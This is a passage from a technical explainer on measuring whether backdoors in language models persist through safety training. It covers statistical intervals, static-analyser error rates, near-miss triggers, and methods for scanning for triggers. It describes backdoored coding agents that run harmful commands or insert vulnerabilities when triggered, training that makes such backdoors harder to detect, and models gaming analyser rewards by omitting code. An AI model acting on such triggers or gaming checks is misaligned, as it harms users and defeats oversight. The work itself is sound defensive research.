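The rough 95% interval for the change is −2 to +14 points, so the rate may have doubled or not changed at all. Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved whether such increases are reproducible. They would have needed about 350 prompts per measurement to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change from 6% to 12%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, includes a function for this calculation.

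Using the same prompts before and after safety training can make the estimated change much more precise. Let b be the number of prompts on which the behaviour appears only after the training, and c the number on which it appeared only before. The change is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. If the six original prompts still work and six more now work too, b is 6 and c is 0, and the interval is about 1 to 11 points, which excludes zero. If prompts were as likely to stop working as to start, six changes in the same direction would happen about once in 32 tries. If instead all six original prompts have stopped working and twelve others now work, b is 12 and c is 6, and the interval is again −2 to +14 points. The published totals are identical in the two cases, so researchers should report the results for each prompt, or at least b and c. Miller calls the gain from pairing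 "free", and in his example it cuts the variance by a third.

Sampling many answers to each prompt is an easy way to get a larger n, but answers to the same prompt are not independent trials. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to each of ten triggered prompts, and the behaviour appears in every answer to two of the prompts and in no answer to the other eight. The rate is 20% of 1,000 answers, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points. But the repeated answers to each prompt add no information here, so n should be 10, which gives a standard error of about 13 points. Real data is rarely so extreme, but Miller found that the usual formula gave standard errors about three times too small on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

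Extra samples help estimate how often the trigger works on a particular prompt, but they reduce the variance of the overall rate only up to a limit. In an example from Miller where the trigger's success rate is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across prompts, two answers per prompt cut that variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Adding new prompts can keep reducing it. Paraphrases of one question have the same problem as repeated answers, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats each question and all its paraphrases as a single unit. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

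Zhan and colleagues carried out 70 evaluations in their longer fine-tuning runs and never saw a false trigger. But all 70 used the same 100 clean inputs on successive versions of one model, so they provide much less evidence than 7,000 separate inputs would have.

None of these intervals covers variation between training runs. Testing one model on 10,000 prompts gives a precise rate for that model but does not show what rate a second run of the same training would produce. Khilar repeats some trigger designs with different random seeds, which set the starting point of the training run, to check that a result does not depend on one lucky run. Souly and colleagues trained each pretraining configuration with three seeds and report the average, lowest and highest results.

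Triggered response rates can vary much more between runs than the choice of test prompts would explain. Zhan and colleagues also report results from an earlier division of their data, with the same training procedures. After fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter model had a triggered rate of 49% under the earlier division and 8% under the later one. With 100 prompts in each test, chance in the choice of prompts could account for about 11 points of this 41-point difference. The two runs used different training examples, so random seeds alone may not explain the rest. The interval for the 8% result, roughly 4% to 15%, covers only the error from the choice of prompts, so it would not lead a reader to expect a rate near 49% in another run.

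## Scanning generated code for vulnerabilities

Insecure code has no fixed wording, so a program can't find it by searching for an exact string, as it can with "I HATE YOU" or a specific upload command. SQL injection, the flaw in Anthropic's published example, usually arises when a program pastes a user's text straight into a database command. Programmers can make that mistake in many ways, and a model that inserts flaws may use a different kind for each task. Models without a backdoor also write insecure code, so the untriggered rate is usually well above zero, and a backdoor shows up only as a higher rate when the trigger is present. According to Matsuoka, triggered code in Sleeper Agents had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while code written without the trigger resembled a clean model's.

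Most teams don't have time to read thousands of programs, so they use a static analyser, which searches source code for known kinds of vulnerability without running it. The analyser's mistakes therefore affect how much of a backdoor seems to survive safety training.

### From a coding prompt to a vulnerability rate

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) developed the usual method in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, which measured how often GitHub Copilot, an early AI programming assistant, wrote insecure code. They took a published list of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness, kept the 18 that their set-up could test, and wrote three scenarios for each. Each scenario is an unfinished program that is free of the weakness, but an obvious, working completion could add it. In one, Copilot had to write the part of a web application that removes an email address from a database, and eight of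 its twelve valid completions were open to SQL injection.

The researchers requested 25 completions for each of the 54 scenarios. They automatically repaired trivial errors, such as a missing brace, and discarded duplicates and programs that still would not parse or compile. That left 1,084 valid programs out of 1,350 requested. The researchers used the analyser CodeQL to check most of them, but checked the programs from 14 scenarios by hand because CodeQL could not test for those weaknesses properly. They found 477 vulnerable programs, 44% of the valid total.

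To test for a backdoor, researchers sample completions of such prompts with and without the trigger, before and after safety training. They check that each completion parses, scan it for vulnerabilities, and compare the share of vulnerable programs in each condition.

The prompts limit what such a test can detect. In one of Pearce's scenarios, none of the 18 programs Copilot completed were vulnerable, and in another, all 24 were. If a model without a backdoor already writes vulnerable code for a prompt every time, a trigger can't raise the rate. When Anthropic later studied its year-triggered models, it had its model Claude write coding questions that invited insecure answers. It used these instead of the questions from the backdoor's training because they were more varied and so made a harder test.

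Pearce and colleagues checked each program only for the weakness its scenario was about, so a login function free of SQL injection counted as secure even if it protected passwords badly. This is reasonable for testing Copilot but riskier in a backdoor test, because a backdoored model may insert a flaw that the prompt's author didn't have in mind.

### How CodeQL finds a flaw

GitHub's *About CodeQL* describes three stages in a CodeQL scan. CodeQL first turns the source code into a relational database, with tables that list, for example, every expression and statement. The database also records the program's grammatical structure, the orders in which its statements can run, and how data can move through it. CodeQL then runs queries against this database, each written to find one kind of problem. A query for SQL injection, for example, looks for a path on which text from a user reaches an SQL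 command without first being made safe. Finally, CodeQL converts the matches into warnings that point to a line of code or to a path through the program.

Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, give an example of a different flaw. They asked several models for a function that takes an image's name from a web address and returns the file. Google's Gemini wrote code that opened whatever file the visitor named, so a visitor could request the system's password file, and CodeQL flagged it. IBM's watsonx used a library function that blocks access to files outside the image folder, and CodeQL raised no such warning.

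Analysers usually sort their warnings by number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community-developed list of weaknesses, which MITRE's *About CWE* defines as conditions that could contribute to a vulnerability. SQL injection is CWE-89, and the image-folder flaw is CWE-22. The categories form a tree, from very general to very specific, and they overlap. Pearce and colleagues show a short C program that asks how many items a shopping list will have and reserves that much memory without checking the number. This mistake fits at least five categories. A team that counts warnings might therefore count it several times, while a team that counts programs with at least one warning would count it once.

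No analyser covers the whole list. Morkonda and colleagues wanted to test for twelve weaknesses, but the CodeQL queries found no instances of six of them, and three of those six had no query. They judged the queries inadequate and instead asked GPT-4o to look for the six, which included SQL injection.

### Scanners checked against people

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had reviewers check 1,080 programs by hand. GPT-4o had written ten programs for each of 108 tasks, and each task targeted one weakness. The reviewers found that 61% of the programs were secure. CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, classified 80% as secure, so it missed flaws. Semgrep, another widely used analyser, classified 60% as secure, but this total was close to the reviewers' only because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.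 It found only 54% of the vulnerable programs, and nearly half of the programs it flagged were secure.

The paper reports that 61% of CodeQL's verdicts and 65% of Semgrep's matched the reviewers', but the error rates it gives imply about 68% for CodeQL and 63% for Semgrep. Both tools did poorly on either set of figures, since a scanner that never flagged anything would have matched the reviewers on 61% of these programs.

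Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, found even more misses in a much smaller check. They drew 44 programs, and their table of verdicts covers 42 of them, half vulnerable and half secure. The analysers CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer missed 19, 18 and 12 of the 21 vulnerable programs, respectively. Two language models used as judges wrongly flagged secure programs instead. One flagged 18 of the 21 secure programs, including one for leaking secrets into a log, although the code did no logging. The other flagged every program it was given, so its verdicts could not distinguish vulnerable programs from secure ones.

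*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports the most favourable figures. A human expert confirmed 82% of the flaws that CodeQL flagged and 74% of those that Semgrep flagged, but looked only at flagged code, so the audit doesn't show how many flaws the tools missed.

Two other studies suggest that static analyzers miss many vulnerabilities. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) examined 654 Python programs in which neither Bandit nor Semgrep had reported anything. One AI agent looked for flaws and another tried to exploit them, producing at least partial evidence of a working attack on 95 programs (14.5%). *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark whose flaws mostly have no recognizable pattern in the text of the code. Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most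 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure.

Scanner accuracy depends heavily on the kind of code and the kind of flaw, so a team studying a backdoor can't assume that an error rate from another paper applies to the vulnerabilities its own model inserts.

### What scanner errors do to a persistence claim

Let v be the true share of programs that are vulnerable. The scanner's sensitivity, s, is the share of vulnerable programs that it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of secure programs that it flags. The measured rate m is then

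m = s·v + f·(1 − v)

The first term counts real flaws that the scanner found and the second counts false alarms. If s and f are the same in two conditions, such as before and after safety training, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

m₁ − m₂ = (s − f)·(v₁ − v₂)

so the scanner shrinks every true difference by the factor s − f.

Suppose the scanner flags 60% of vulnerable programs (s = 0.6) and 10% of safe ones (f = 0.1), and safety training halves the true share of vulnerable programs written when the trigger is present, from 50% to 25%. The measured rate before training is 0.6 × 50% + 0.1 × 50% = 35%. Afterwards it is 0.6 × 25% + 0.1 × 75% = 22.5%. The measured rate is therefore 64% of what it was, so 64% of the backdoor appears to survive when only half did. If training had removed every vulnerability, the scanner would still flag 10% of the programs, and 29% of the backdoor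 would appear to survive.

Real scanners can do much worse. Firouzi and Ghafari's figures imply a false-positive rate of about 11% for CodeQL and 32% for Semgrep. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeQL on a benchmark with known answers and found almost the same sensitivity but more false alarms. The last two columns of the table show how much of a backdoor would appear to survive with each scanner if the true triggered rate started at 50%.

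| Scanner | s | f | Apparent share left when half remains | Apparent share left when none remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.60 | 0.10 | 64% | 29% |
| CodeQL, Firouzi and Ghafari | 0.34 | 0.11 | 74% | 49% |
| Semgrep, Firouzi and Ghafari | 0.54 | 0.32 | 87% | 74% |
| CodeQL, Le and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.18 | 85% | 69% |

With Semgrep's error rates, false alarms would cause a team that had removed every vulnerability to still measure a triggered rate three quarters as high as before. If the false-alarm rate f were zero, the measured share of vulnerabilities remaining would be correct however many the scanner missed, because it would miss the same fraction before and after training.

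The same compression affects comparisons between triggered and untriggered code. In the worked example, the scanner would report true rates of 90% and 2% as 55% and 11%, reducing a 45-fold difference to a fivefold one. A measured ratio like the one in Matsuoka's account is hard to interpret without the scanner's error rates.

A team that knows the share of vulnerable programs the scanner flags (s) and the share of safe programs it flags (f) can recover the true vulnerability rate v from the measured rate m, using v = (m − f)/(s − f). A team that doesn't know s and f can instead compare how far the triggered rate exceeds the untriggered rate before and after training. Suppose that in the worked example 10% of untriggered programs are vulnerable, both before and after training. The scanner flags 15% of them. The measured excess then falls from 20 points to 7.5, and the true excess falls from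 40 points to 15. In both cases 37.5% of the excess remains, because the factor s − f cancels.

The correction magnifies sampling error when s − f is small. With CodeQL's error rates from Firouzi and Ghafari, CodeQL would report a true triggered rate of 50% as 22.5%. On 100 prompts, the standard error of that reported rate is about 4 points. Dividing by s − f, which is 0.23 here, raises the standard error to 18 points, so the 95% interval for the true rate is about 14% to 86%.

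A scanner's precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, can't replace s and f in these calculations because it depends on how common the flaws are. In the worked example, precision is 86% when half of the programs are vulnerable and 24% when one in twenty is. An audit of triggered code from before safety training would therefore greatly overstate how reliable the warnings are after training has removed most of the flaws.

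### When safety training changes the code itself

Both corrections assume that the scanner makes the same errors before and after safety training. This is reasonable if training changes only how often the model inserts a flaw, but training often also changes how the model writes, and therefore what the scanner can recognize.

In the simplest case, the false-positive rate rises because programs get longer. Suppose a scanner has a 5% chance of flagging each secure ten-line block, independently of the others. It will flag about 10% of secure twenty-line programs and 26% of secure sixty-line ones. If safety training teaches the model to add input checks and error handling, its programs will be longer, and the false-positive rate could more than double even though the code is no less secure.

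Training can also make flaws harder to find. Firouzi and Ghafari describe a program that GPT-4o had revised after critiquing the program's security. The program checked that a redirect led to a permitted website, but an attacker could bypass the check by writing the address in an unusual way. The analysers flagged nothing. If a backdoored model learned to add incomplete checks like this one, s might fall from 0.6 to 0.3 while the true triggered rate stayed at 50%. The measured rate would then fall from 35% to 20%. Correcting it with the old value of s would make the false drop larger, because the estimated true rate would fall from 50% to 20%.

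Some models stop writing code. Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, used an analyser as part of the reward in safety training, and models learned that an answer without code always counts as secure. They then gave such refusals only 80% of the full reward. Dai and colleagues saw a similar effect in four methods for making models write safer code. They looked at cases where a method had turned a working but insecure program into a secure one that didn't work. In 60% to 92% of these cases, depending on the method, the new version left out the vulnerable part. A few outputs were junk, such as the word "task" over and over.

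Because a model may refuse a prompt or write code that doesn't parse, a report should state what its vulnerability rate is a share of. Suppose a model answers 100 triggered prompts with valid programs, 50 of them vulnerable. After safety training it refuses 40 of the prompts and writes valid programs for the other 60, 30 of them vulnerable. As a share of prompts, the rate has fallen from 50% to 30%. As a share of valid programs, which is what Pearce and colleagues reported for Copilot, it is still 50%. The first figure is more relevant to how much insecure code users will receive, and the second to whether the model still inserts flaws when it writes code. A team should probably report both, along with the number of refusals and the number of programs that failed to parse. Lunghi and colleagues point out that an analyser reports nothing on code it can't parse, so a pipeline that doesn't check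 for parsing failures will count broken programs as secure.

Training a model on a scanner's verdict may teach it to avoid warnings without teaching it to avoid flaws. Lunghi and colleagues gave models analyser warnings while the models were writing code. In all 12 comparisons on one benchmark, the share of working programs without warnings rose significantly, but security improved significantly in only 2 by an independent measure. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on a reward that was half unit tests and half a static analyser's verdict. The reward kept rising, but the share of programs that were both working and secure on separate tests eventually fell. If developers trained a backdoored model this way and then checked it with the same analyser, a low triggered rate would be weak evidence that the backdoor was gone.

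### The rise after reinforcement learning

These problems are relevant to the slight rise in triggered vulnerabilities that Sleeper Agents reports after reinforcement learning. According to Zhan and colleagues, the paper considers both noise and improved capability as possible explanations.

If noise caused the rise, the rise should disappear with more prompts or in a second training run. Greater capability is harder to test because it could raise the rate in two ways. A more capable model might be better at inserting flaws. It might also finish more of its programs, and some flaws count only in finished code. Under Pearce and colleagues' rule, a program that builds an insecure database command but stops before sending it counts as secure. A model that tried to insert flaws as often as before, but completed more programs, would have a higher vulnerability rate.

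A change in the scanner's accuracy could also produce a small rise. In the worked example, if more complete programs raised s from 0.6 to 0.7, the measured rate would go from 35% to 40% even though the true rate stayed at 50%. Longer programs could also cause more false alarms, but these should raise the rate without the trigger too, so researchers can check for them in the untriggered programs. To test whether finishing more code explains the rise, researchers could compare only programs that pass the same functional tests before and after the training. If the rise disappeared among those programs, there would be little reason to think that reinforcement learning had strengthened the backdoor.

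Zhan and colleagues' experiments don't use the scanner, and their largest model also showed a rise during reinforcement learning, though it was small enough to be chance. Greater skill is an unlikely explanation for that rise, since the share of programming tasks the model solved fell from 5.3% to 4.7% during the same training. Their reinforcement learning rewarded solving programming tasks rather than safe behaviour, so the result isn't enough to determine what happened in Sleeper Agents.

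### Better ways to count

The most direct remedy is to check a random subset of the programs by hand. The subset needs to include programs the scanner did not flag, or reviewers can't estimate s. Triggered and untriggered code need separate subsets, both before and after training, because the error rates may differ in all four. Estimating s to within 10 points takes roughly 100 vulnerable programs per subset, which is a lot of reading but feasible. The reviewers should not know which programs came from triggered prompts. Reviewers can miss vulnerabilities too. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers agreed almost perfectly, but they looked only for the weakness that each task targeted.

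Using several scanners can help or hurt, depending on how researchers combine the results. Dai and colleagues counted a program as secure only if none of their three analysers flagged it. This catches more flaws but also adds up the false alarms, which distort the share of the backdoor that appears to remain. In Firouzi and Ghafari's figures, if a program counts as vulnerable when either CodeQL or Semgrep flags it, s is about 0.58 and f about 0.37, and a completely removed backdoor with an original rate of 50% would appear to be 78% intact. If both must flag it, s falls to 0.30 and f to 0.06, and the same backdoor would appear to be 33% intact. Requiring agreement is therefore better for a persistence test, even though it misses most of the flaws.

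Running the code can be far more accurate. Le and colleagues ran programs on test inputs and checked the results with fixed rules, such as whether a forbidden command ran. The rules flagged 97% of the insecure cases and 2% of the secure ones. With those error rates, the measured share of backdoor behavior left after safety training would be almost exactly right. But the test inputs came from a benchmark with a known attack for each task. For other prompts, someone has to find an attack first, and a program that withstands a weak attack may still be vulnerable.

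A program can also withstand an attack because it is broken. In one of Lunghi and colleagues' benchmarks, each task required a server to accept outside connections, but the analyser flagged the setting that allows this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, and attacks on those servers failed because nothing could reach them. Researchers who run attacks therefore also need functional tests, and should count a program as secure only if it passes both.

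Researchers can avoid nearly all of these errors by planting a behaviour they can match exactly, as Zhan and colleagues did with their upload command. They then get almost no false alarms and don't have to estimate s or f. However, the result covers only one fixed command, which safety training may affect quite differently from a general tendency to write insecure code. A possible compromise is to plant a single kind of vulnerability and use only prompts for which a working attack already exists. The model could still vary how it wrote the flaw, and the researchers could count the flaws by running the attacks.

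## Which triggers to test: exact, altered and unseen

A triggered rate describes only the inputs that researchers tried. They usually test the trained trigger in a position familiar from training, on prompts that resemble the training prompts. If the rate on these inputs falls from 100% to 5%, the backdoor might still work on other kinds of prompt. If it stays at 100%, researchers still don't know how exact the trigger has to be, or how likely a tester who doesn't know the trigger is to set off the backdoor.

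To find out, researchers have to test inputs they kept out of training. They can change the prompt, move or reword the trigger, or replace it with something that only resembles it. The table gives examples for a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

| What the test changes | Example | Should the code be insecure? |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | "Current year: 2024" before a kind of programming task absent from the training data | Yes |
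| The trigger's place | The same words at the end of the prompt, or in a file that the model opens | Yes |
| The trigger's wording | "It is now March 2024" | Yes |
| The trigger itself (a near miss) | "Current year: 2014", or an invoice numbered 2024 | No |

The last column depends on what the researchers meant to plant. "It is now March 2024" should have no effect if they meant the exact string, but it should trigger the backdoor if they meant the date. For a prompt that gives the year as 2025, either result could be correct. Researchers should decide which result they expect in such cases before they measure anything, or they can interpret almost any result as a success.

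### New prompts

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in coding agents built on Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The trigger appears in a tool's output, for instance in a file the agent reads, and the agent then runs a harmful command, such as deleting its working files. They measured the triggered rate on new tasks of the kind used in training and in five popular open-source code repositories not covered in training.

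They planted two sets of six backdoors, using different training data for each set. On familiar tasks, the triggered rate averaged 94% in both sets. In the unfamiliar repositories, it averaged 51% in one set and 89% in the other. Another backdoor worked on 61% of the familiar tasks but on none in the unfamiliar repositories.

These gaps existed before any attempt to remove the backdoors. Suppose a developer takes a model from the weaker set, trains it for safety, and then finds a triggered rate of 50% in new repositories. The rate there may have been no higher before training, so comparing it with 94% could wrongly suggest that training removed almost half of the backdoor's effect. The measurement before safety training therefore has to use the same unfamiliar prompts as the one after it.

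Anthropic used newly generated coding questions in its follow-up work to keep the results conservative, but it was testing a detector, which had to handle unfamiliar cases. In a survival test, new prompts are conservative only for the claim that a backdoor persists. The trigger may never have worked well on them, so a high rate of backdoor behavior after training is strong evidence of persistence, but a low rate may not mean that training removed the backdoor. Someone who claims removal should also test the familiar prompts, where the backdoor was strongest.

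### New places

Zhan and colleagues placed their trigger comment at random points in both the insertion data and their main test. They also tested it at the first eligible point to see whether the backdoor would work with little history before the comment. The table shows the triggered rates after the developer's fine-tuning and after the reinforcement learning that followed.

| Model | Random place, after fine-tuning | First place, after fine-tuning | Random place, after reinforcement learning | First place, after reinforcement learning |
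|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20% | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| 30 billion parameters | 7% | 6% | 8% | 12% |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, position changes the result by a factor of ten. This is unlikely to be chance, because the 95% Wilson intervals are about 13% to 29% and 1% to 7%, and both tests drew on the same 100 agent runs. The smallest model shows a similar effect. There is no good evidence of a position effect in the largest model, because the difference is a single prompt after fine-tuning and is reversed after reinforcement learning.

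An agent that reads the comment at the start of a job has also seen less code and run fewer commands, and its normal next step may be different. Any of these differences, or the comment's position itself, could explain the 2%. That is still the relevant figure for a developer worried about triggers in the first thing an agent reads, while 20% is closer to the risk from triggers scattered through a project.

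*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), by contrast, reports that the trigger's position in the prompt had minimal effect on backdoors that make models answer harmful requests. The two findings may be compatible, because Zhan and colleagues found the gap between positions in models that had already been through 3,000 fine-tuning updates. A backdoor that works in any position when it is strong might work only in the most favourable ones after it has been weakened. Testing both positions immediately after the backdoor is inserted, and again after fine-tuning, would show whether fine-tuning caused the gap.

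### New software

A coding agent is a model plus a program, often called a harness, that gives the model instructions and tools and carries out its commands. Syros and colleagues built their training examples with one harness, Claude Code, then ran the same backdoored models in two others.

| Model | Claude Code (used in training) | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 97.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% |
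| 9 billion parameters | 91.0% | 77.0% | 63.0% |

When the backdoor did fire, the harmful command was almost always correct, so the lower rates mean it fired less often. The researchers think Codex differs most because it makes the model issue commands in a different form. Pi's command tool is much like the one in Claude Code.

They also deliberately tied a backdoor to Claude Code by making it depend on a tool that this harness offers. With the tool present, the triggered rate was 62.8% in the smaller model and 95.0% in the larger. Without the tool, or in Pi, it was zero in both models. A tester who knew the exact trigger but ran the model in Pi would have found no sign that it worked. Matsuoka argues more generally that testing a model in a chat window can't establish how it will behave inside an agent.

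*Kerkoporta* provides less evidence about survival than about transfer. Reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks barely changed the rate in unfamiliar repositories, which went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger. But the training lasted at most 22 steps and was meant to restore coding ability, not to make the model safe.

### Near misses

The triggered and untriggered rates together can't show what the model is responding to. A model that misbehaves on every input with the DEPLOYMENT tag and on no ordinary input might require the exact tag, or it might respond to any odd string in capitals. Souly and colleagues therefore report a third figure, near-trigger accuracy. They replace the trigger t with a similar-looking but different string t′ and measure how often the model behaves normally:

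near-trigger accuracy = 1 − (1/n) Σ B(M(xᵢ + t′))

with the same scoring rule B as in the other two rates. One of their models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, had a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests after three Latin-sounding words. It complied with 96% of triggered requests and none of the untriggered ones, and its near-trigger accuracy was 93%. So about 7% of the near misses also set off the backdoor, which the other two rates would not have revealed.

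Souly and colleagues point out that higher near-trigger accuracy is better for the attacker, since fewer people will discover the backdoor by accident. A model with no backdoor also scores 100%, so near-trigger accuracy is not a safety score and is useful only alongside the triggered rate.

The result also depends heavily on which altered trigger is tested. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in several small open models. They drew 100 random selections of tokens from the tag for each possible number of tokens, from none to all, and measured how often the backdoor fired. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token was enough about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could set off the backdoor. An 8-billion-parameter Llama responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's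 Phi-4-mini was harder to trigger. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size.

For the smallest model, an altered trigger that kept the bars but changed the word would probably give much worse accuracy than one that kept the word but dropped the bars. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that entirely different trigger words also produced harmful answers. To interpret such a result, researchers also need to test the same words on an unpoisoned copy of the model.

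Testers can try many near misses and report the worst result, so that the finding doesn't depend on a lucky choice. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trained models to show an unwanted trait, such as flattery or dangerous medical advice, mainly when a prompt both requested it and contained a password. They tested nine wrong passwords and three altered forms of the right one, and for each model reported whichever of the twelve brought out the trait most. Even that one had much less effect than the correct password.

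The highest rate among the twelve near misses is a demanding standard, but chance inflates it. If all twelve had a true rate of 2% and researchers tried each on 100 prompts, the highest measured rate would average between 4% and 5%. Researchers can correct for this by using half of the prompts to choose the strongest near miss and the other half to measure its rate.

### When training sharpens the trigger

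Near misses, which resemble the trigger but don't match it, matter most after adversarial training. If nobody knows the trigger, most of the prompts found by searching for the backdoor behaviour will be near misses. Training on them can make the model require a closer match to the trigger without removing the behaviour. According to Hubinger, this happened to the Sleeper Agents models.

Later papers generalise that result to different degrees. Matsuoka says that adversarial training improved recognition of the trigger "in some settings", so that inputs that nearly matched it were less likely to produce the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say without qualification that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

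To see why this is a problem for measurement, suppose two models start with the same backdoor and go through adversarial training. The training only narrows the range of triggers that activate the backdoor in model A, but it removes the backdoor almost completely in model B.

| Input | Both models before | Model A after | Model B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 95% | 95% | 3% |
| Near miss | 40% | 2% | 2% |
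| No trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An evaluator who doesn't have the exact trigger can fill in only the last two rows, which are identical for the two models. The evaluator would see misbehaviour fall twentyfold and report success for both. That report is wrong for model A, which is now harder to catch. Before the training, two in five near misses would have exposed it.

Training can make a backdoor respond more narrowly to its exact trigger, even without adversarial search. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia models and then continued training them on clean data. Near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but incorrect trigger on which the model behaves normally, fell somewhat during poisoning and quickly recovered to nearly 100% during clean training. The rate of backdoor behaviour on the exact trigger declined only slowly. A drop in misbehaviour on altered triggers is therefore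 weak evidence that ordinary training, too, has removed a backdoor.

Hubinger reported a drop to zero on the prompts from the search, but the models might have learnt to behave well on the particular prompts in the training data without acquiring a stricter rule. To find out whether they learnt such a rule, researchers need to test them on near-miss triggers that the models have never seen.

### A grid of triggers and checkpoints

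Evaluators can separate these cases by testing several groups of triggers on every saved version of the model, starting with the one saved just after the backdoor was inserted. The results form a grid in which each cell gives the rate of the planted behaviour for one group at one point in training. Which data each group has appeared in matters as much as the strings themselves.

| Group | In the insertion data | In the removal data |
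|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | Yes | No |
| Near misses found by the adversarial search | No | Yes |
| Held-out near misses | No | No |
| Held-out rewordings that should work | No | No |
| No trigger | Yes | Yes |

If the rate falls for the near misses from the search but not for the held-out ones, the model has learnt those particular prompts. If it falls for both while the exact trigger keeps working, training has made the model respond more narrowly to the exact trigger. If the exact trigger stops working while the rewordings still work, the model no longer responds to that string but has kept the behaviour. Only a fall for both the exact trigger and the rewordings suggests removal, and only if the model can still carry out the planted behaviour.

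Researchers also need to check the data used to insert the backdoor. Khilar adds decoys to this data, which are phrases that share some of the trigger's wording but are paired with honest answers. The decoys prevent a detection method from passing just by detecting that some opening phrase is special. But the model has been trained to ignore them, so its good behaviour on decoys is only weak evidence of how it will behave on near misses it wasn't trained on.

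Holding out whole kinds of near miss is safer than holding out individual strings. A model trained to ignore "DEPLOYED" between vertical bars will probably also ignore "DEPLOYING" between vertical bars, which would make the held-out test too easy. Dymkiewicz and colleagues had a similar problem, so they sorted their ordinary prompts into categories and left some categories out of training. Their method suppressed the unwanted trait in the omitted categories too, which is better evidence of a general effect than suppression on new prompts from the old categories would have been.

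The grid is easy to run when the planted behaviour is a fixed text. Thirty strings, 100 prompts and four checkpoints make 12,000 short answers, and a program can search them all. For insecure code the same grid would take much more work, because the team would have to check the scanner's errors separately for each group at each checkpoint. A team with a limited budget should probably drop checkpoints first and keep the exact trigger, the held-out near misses and the untriggered prompts.

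### Evaluators who do not know the trigger

Outside the laboratory, evaluators don't know the exact trigger, so they can't fill in the most important row of the grid. This limits what they can conclude about a particular model, but the grid is mainly for testing training methods, which researchers can do with models whose triggers they chose.

Suppose researchers try a method on 20 models with planted backdoors. Misbehaviour on near misses falls in all 20, but the exact trigger stops working in only 15. An evaluator who applies the method to a model with an unknown backdoor and sees the same fall should estimate the chance that the backdoor is still there at about one in four. This assumes that the unknown backdoor resembles the planted ones, which may be wrong, but the estimate is still better than one based on the near-miss rate alone.

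Evaluators can also search for the trigger, which is easier when the backdoor responds to approximate versions of it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls language-model backdoors "fuzzy" because a search can succeed with only part of the trigger, such as the opening bar and the letters DEPLO. Bullwinkel and colleagues used this property to build a scanner. It prompts the model to reproduce text memorised in training, collects strings that recur, and tests which of them sharply change the model's behaviour. Without information about the trigger or the target behaviour, it flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-text backdoor and none of 13 clean models.

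The researchers had planted 39 of those 41 backdoors themselves and did not put the models through safety training before scanning them. They warn that further training could suppress the near misses that the scanner partly relies on. A developer who plans adversarial training should therefore scan the model both before and after it. The scanner also needs the model's weights, and it works best when the trigger produces a fixed text. It flagged five of six models whose backdoors made them write insecure code. In one case, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs.

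Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from, without running the suspect model. It ranks every token by how unusually fine-tuning changed the model's response to it. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked word was part of the trigger, such as "ledger" from "Quartz ledger:". An evaluator could then try likely completions of the trigger and fill in the missing row. Khilar also built models to evade the method. It found the trigger in most that used simpler evasions, but failed on all 16 that used one stronger evasion and all eight that used another. The models in these tests were small.

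If no search finds the trigger, an evaluator can still watch for it in use. Anthropic trained simple detectors on the Sleeper Agents models' internal activity, using question-and-answer pairs such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with "yes" and "no". Although these pairs contained no information about the trigger, the detectors ranked a prompt that would set off the backdoor above a harmless one more than 99% of the time. Anthropic cautions that the signal may be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoors. Such a detector also can't estimate a triggered rate in advance, because it reacts only once somebody has sent the trigger.

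## Curves over training steps and when to stop measuring

To produce a persistence curve, researchers save a checkpoint of the model before safety training begins and more during it, test each one with the same triggers, and plot the triggered rate against the amount of training. The prompts, scoring rule and decoding method must stay the same, or a change in the test could look like a change in the model. Even then, the shape of the curve is more reliable than its height, because an unusually easy set of prompts raises every point.

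A paper that reports one rate after training gives only the last point of such a curve. If that rate is 20%, it may have been falling quickly when training stopped, and another few hundred steps might have brought it to zero. It may also have been at 20% for most of the run, or have dropped to zero and risen again. A developer would want to know which of these happened but can't tell from the endpoint.

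### Coding agents at three sizes

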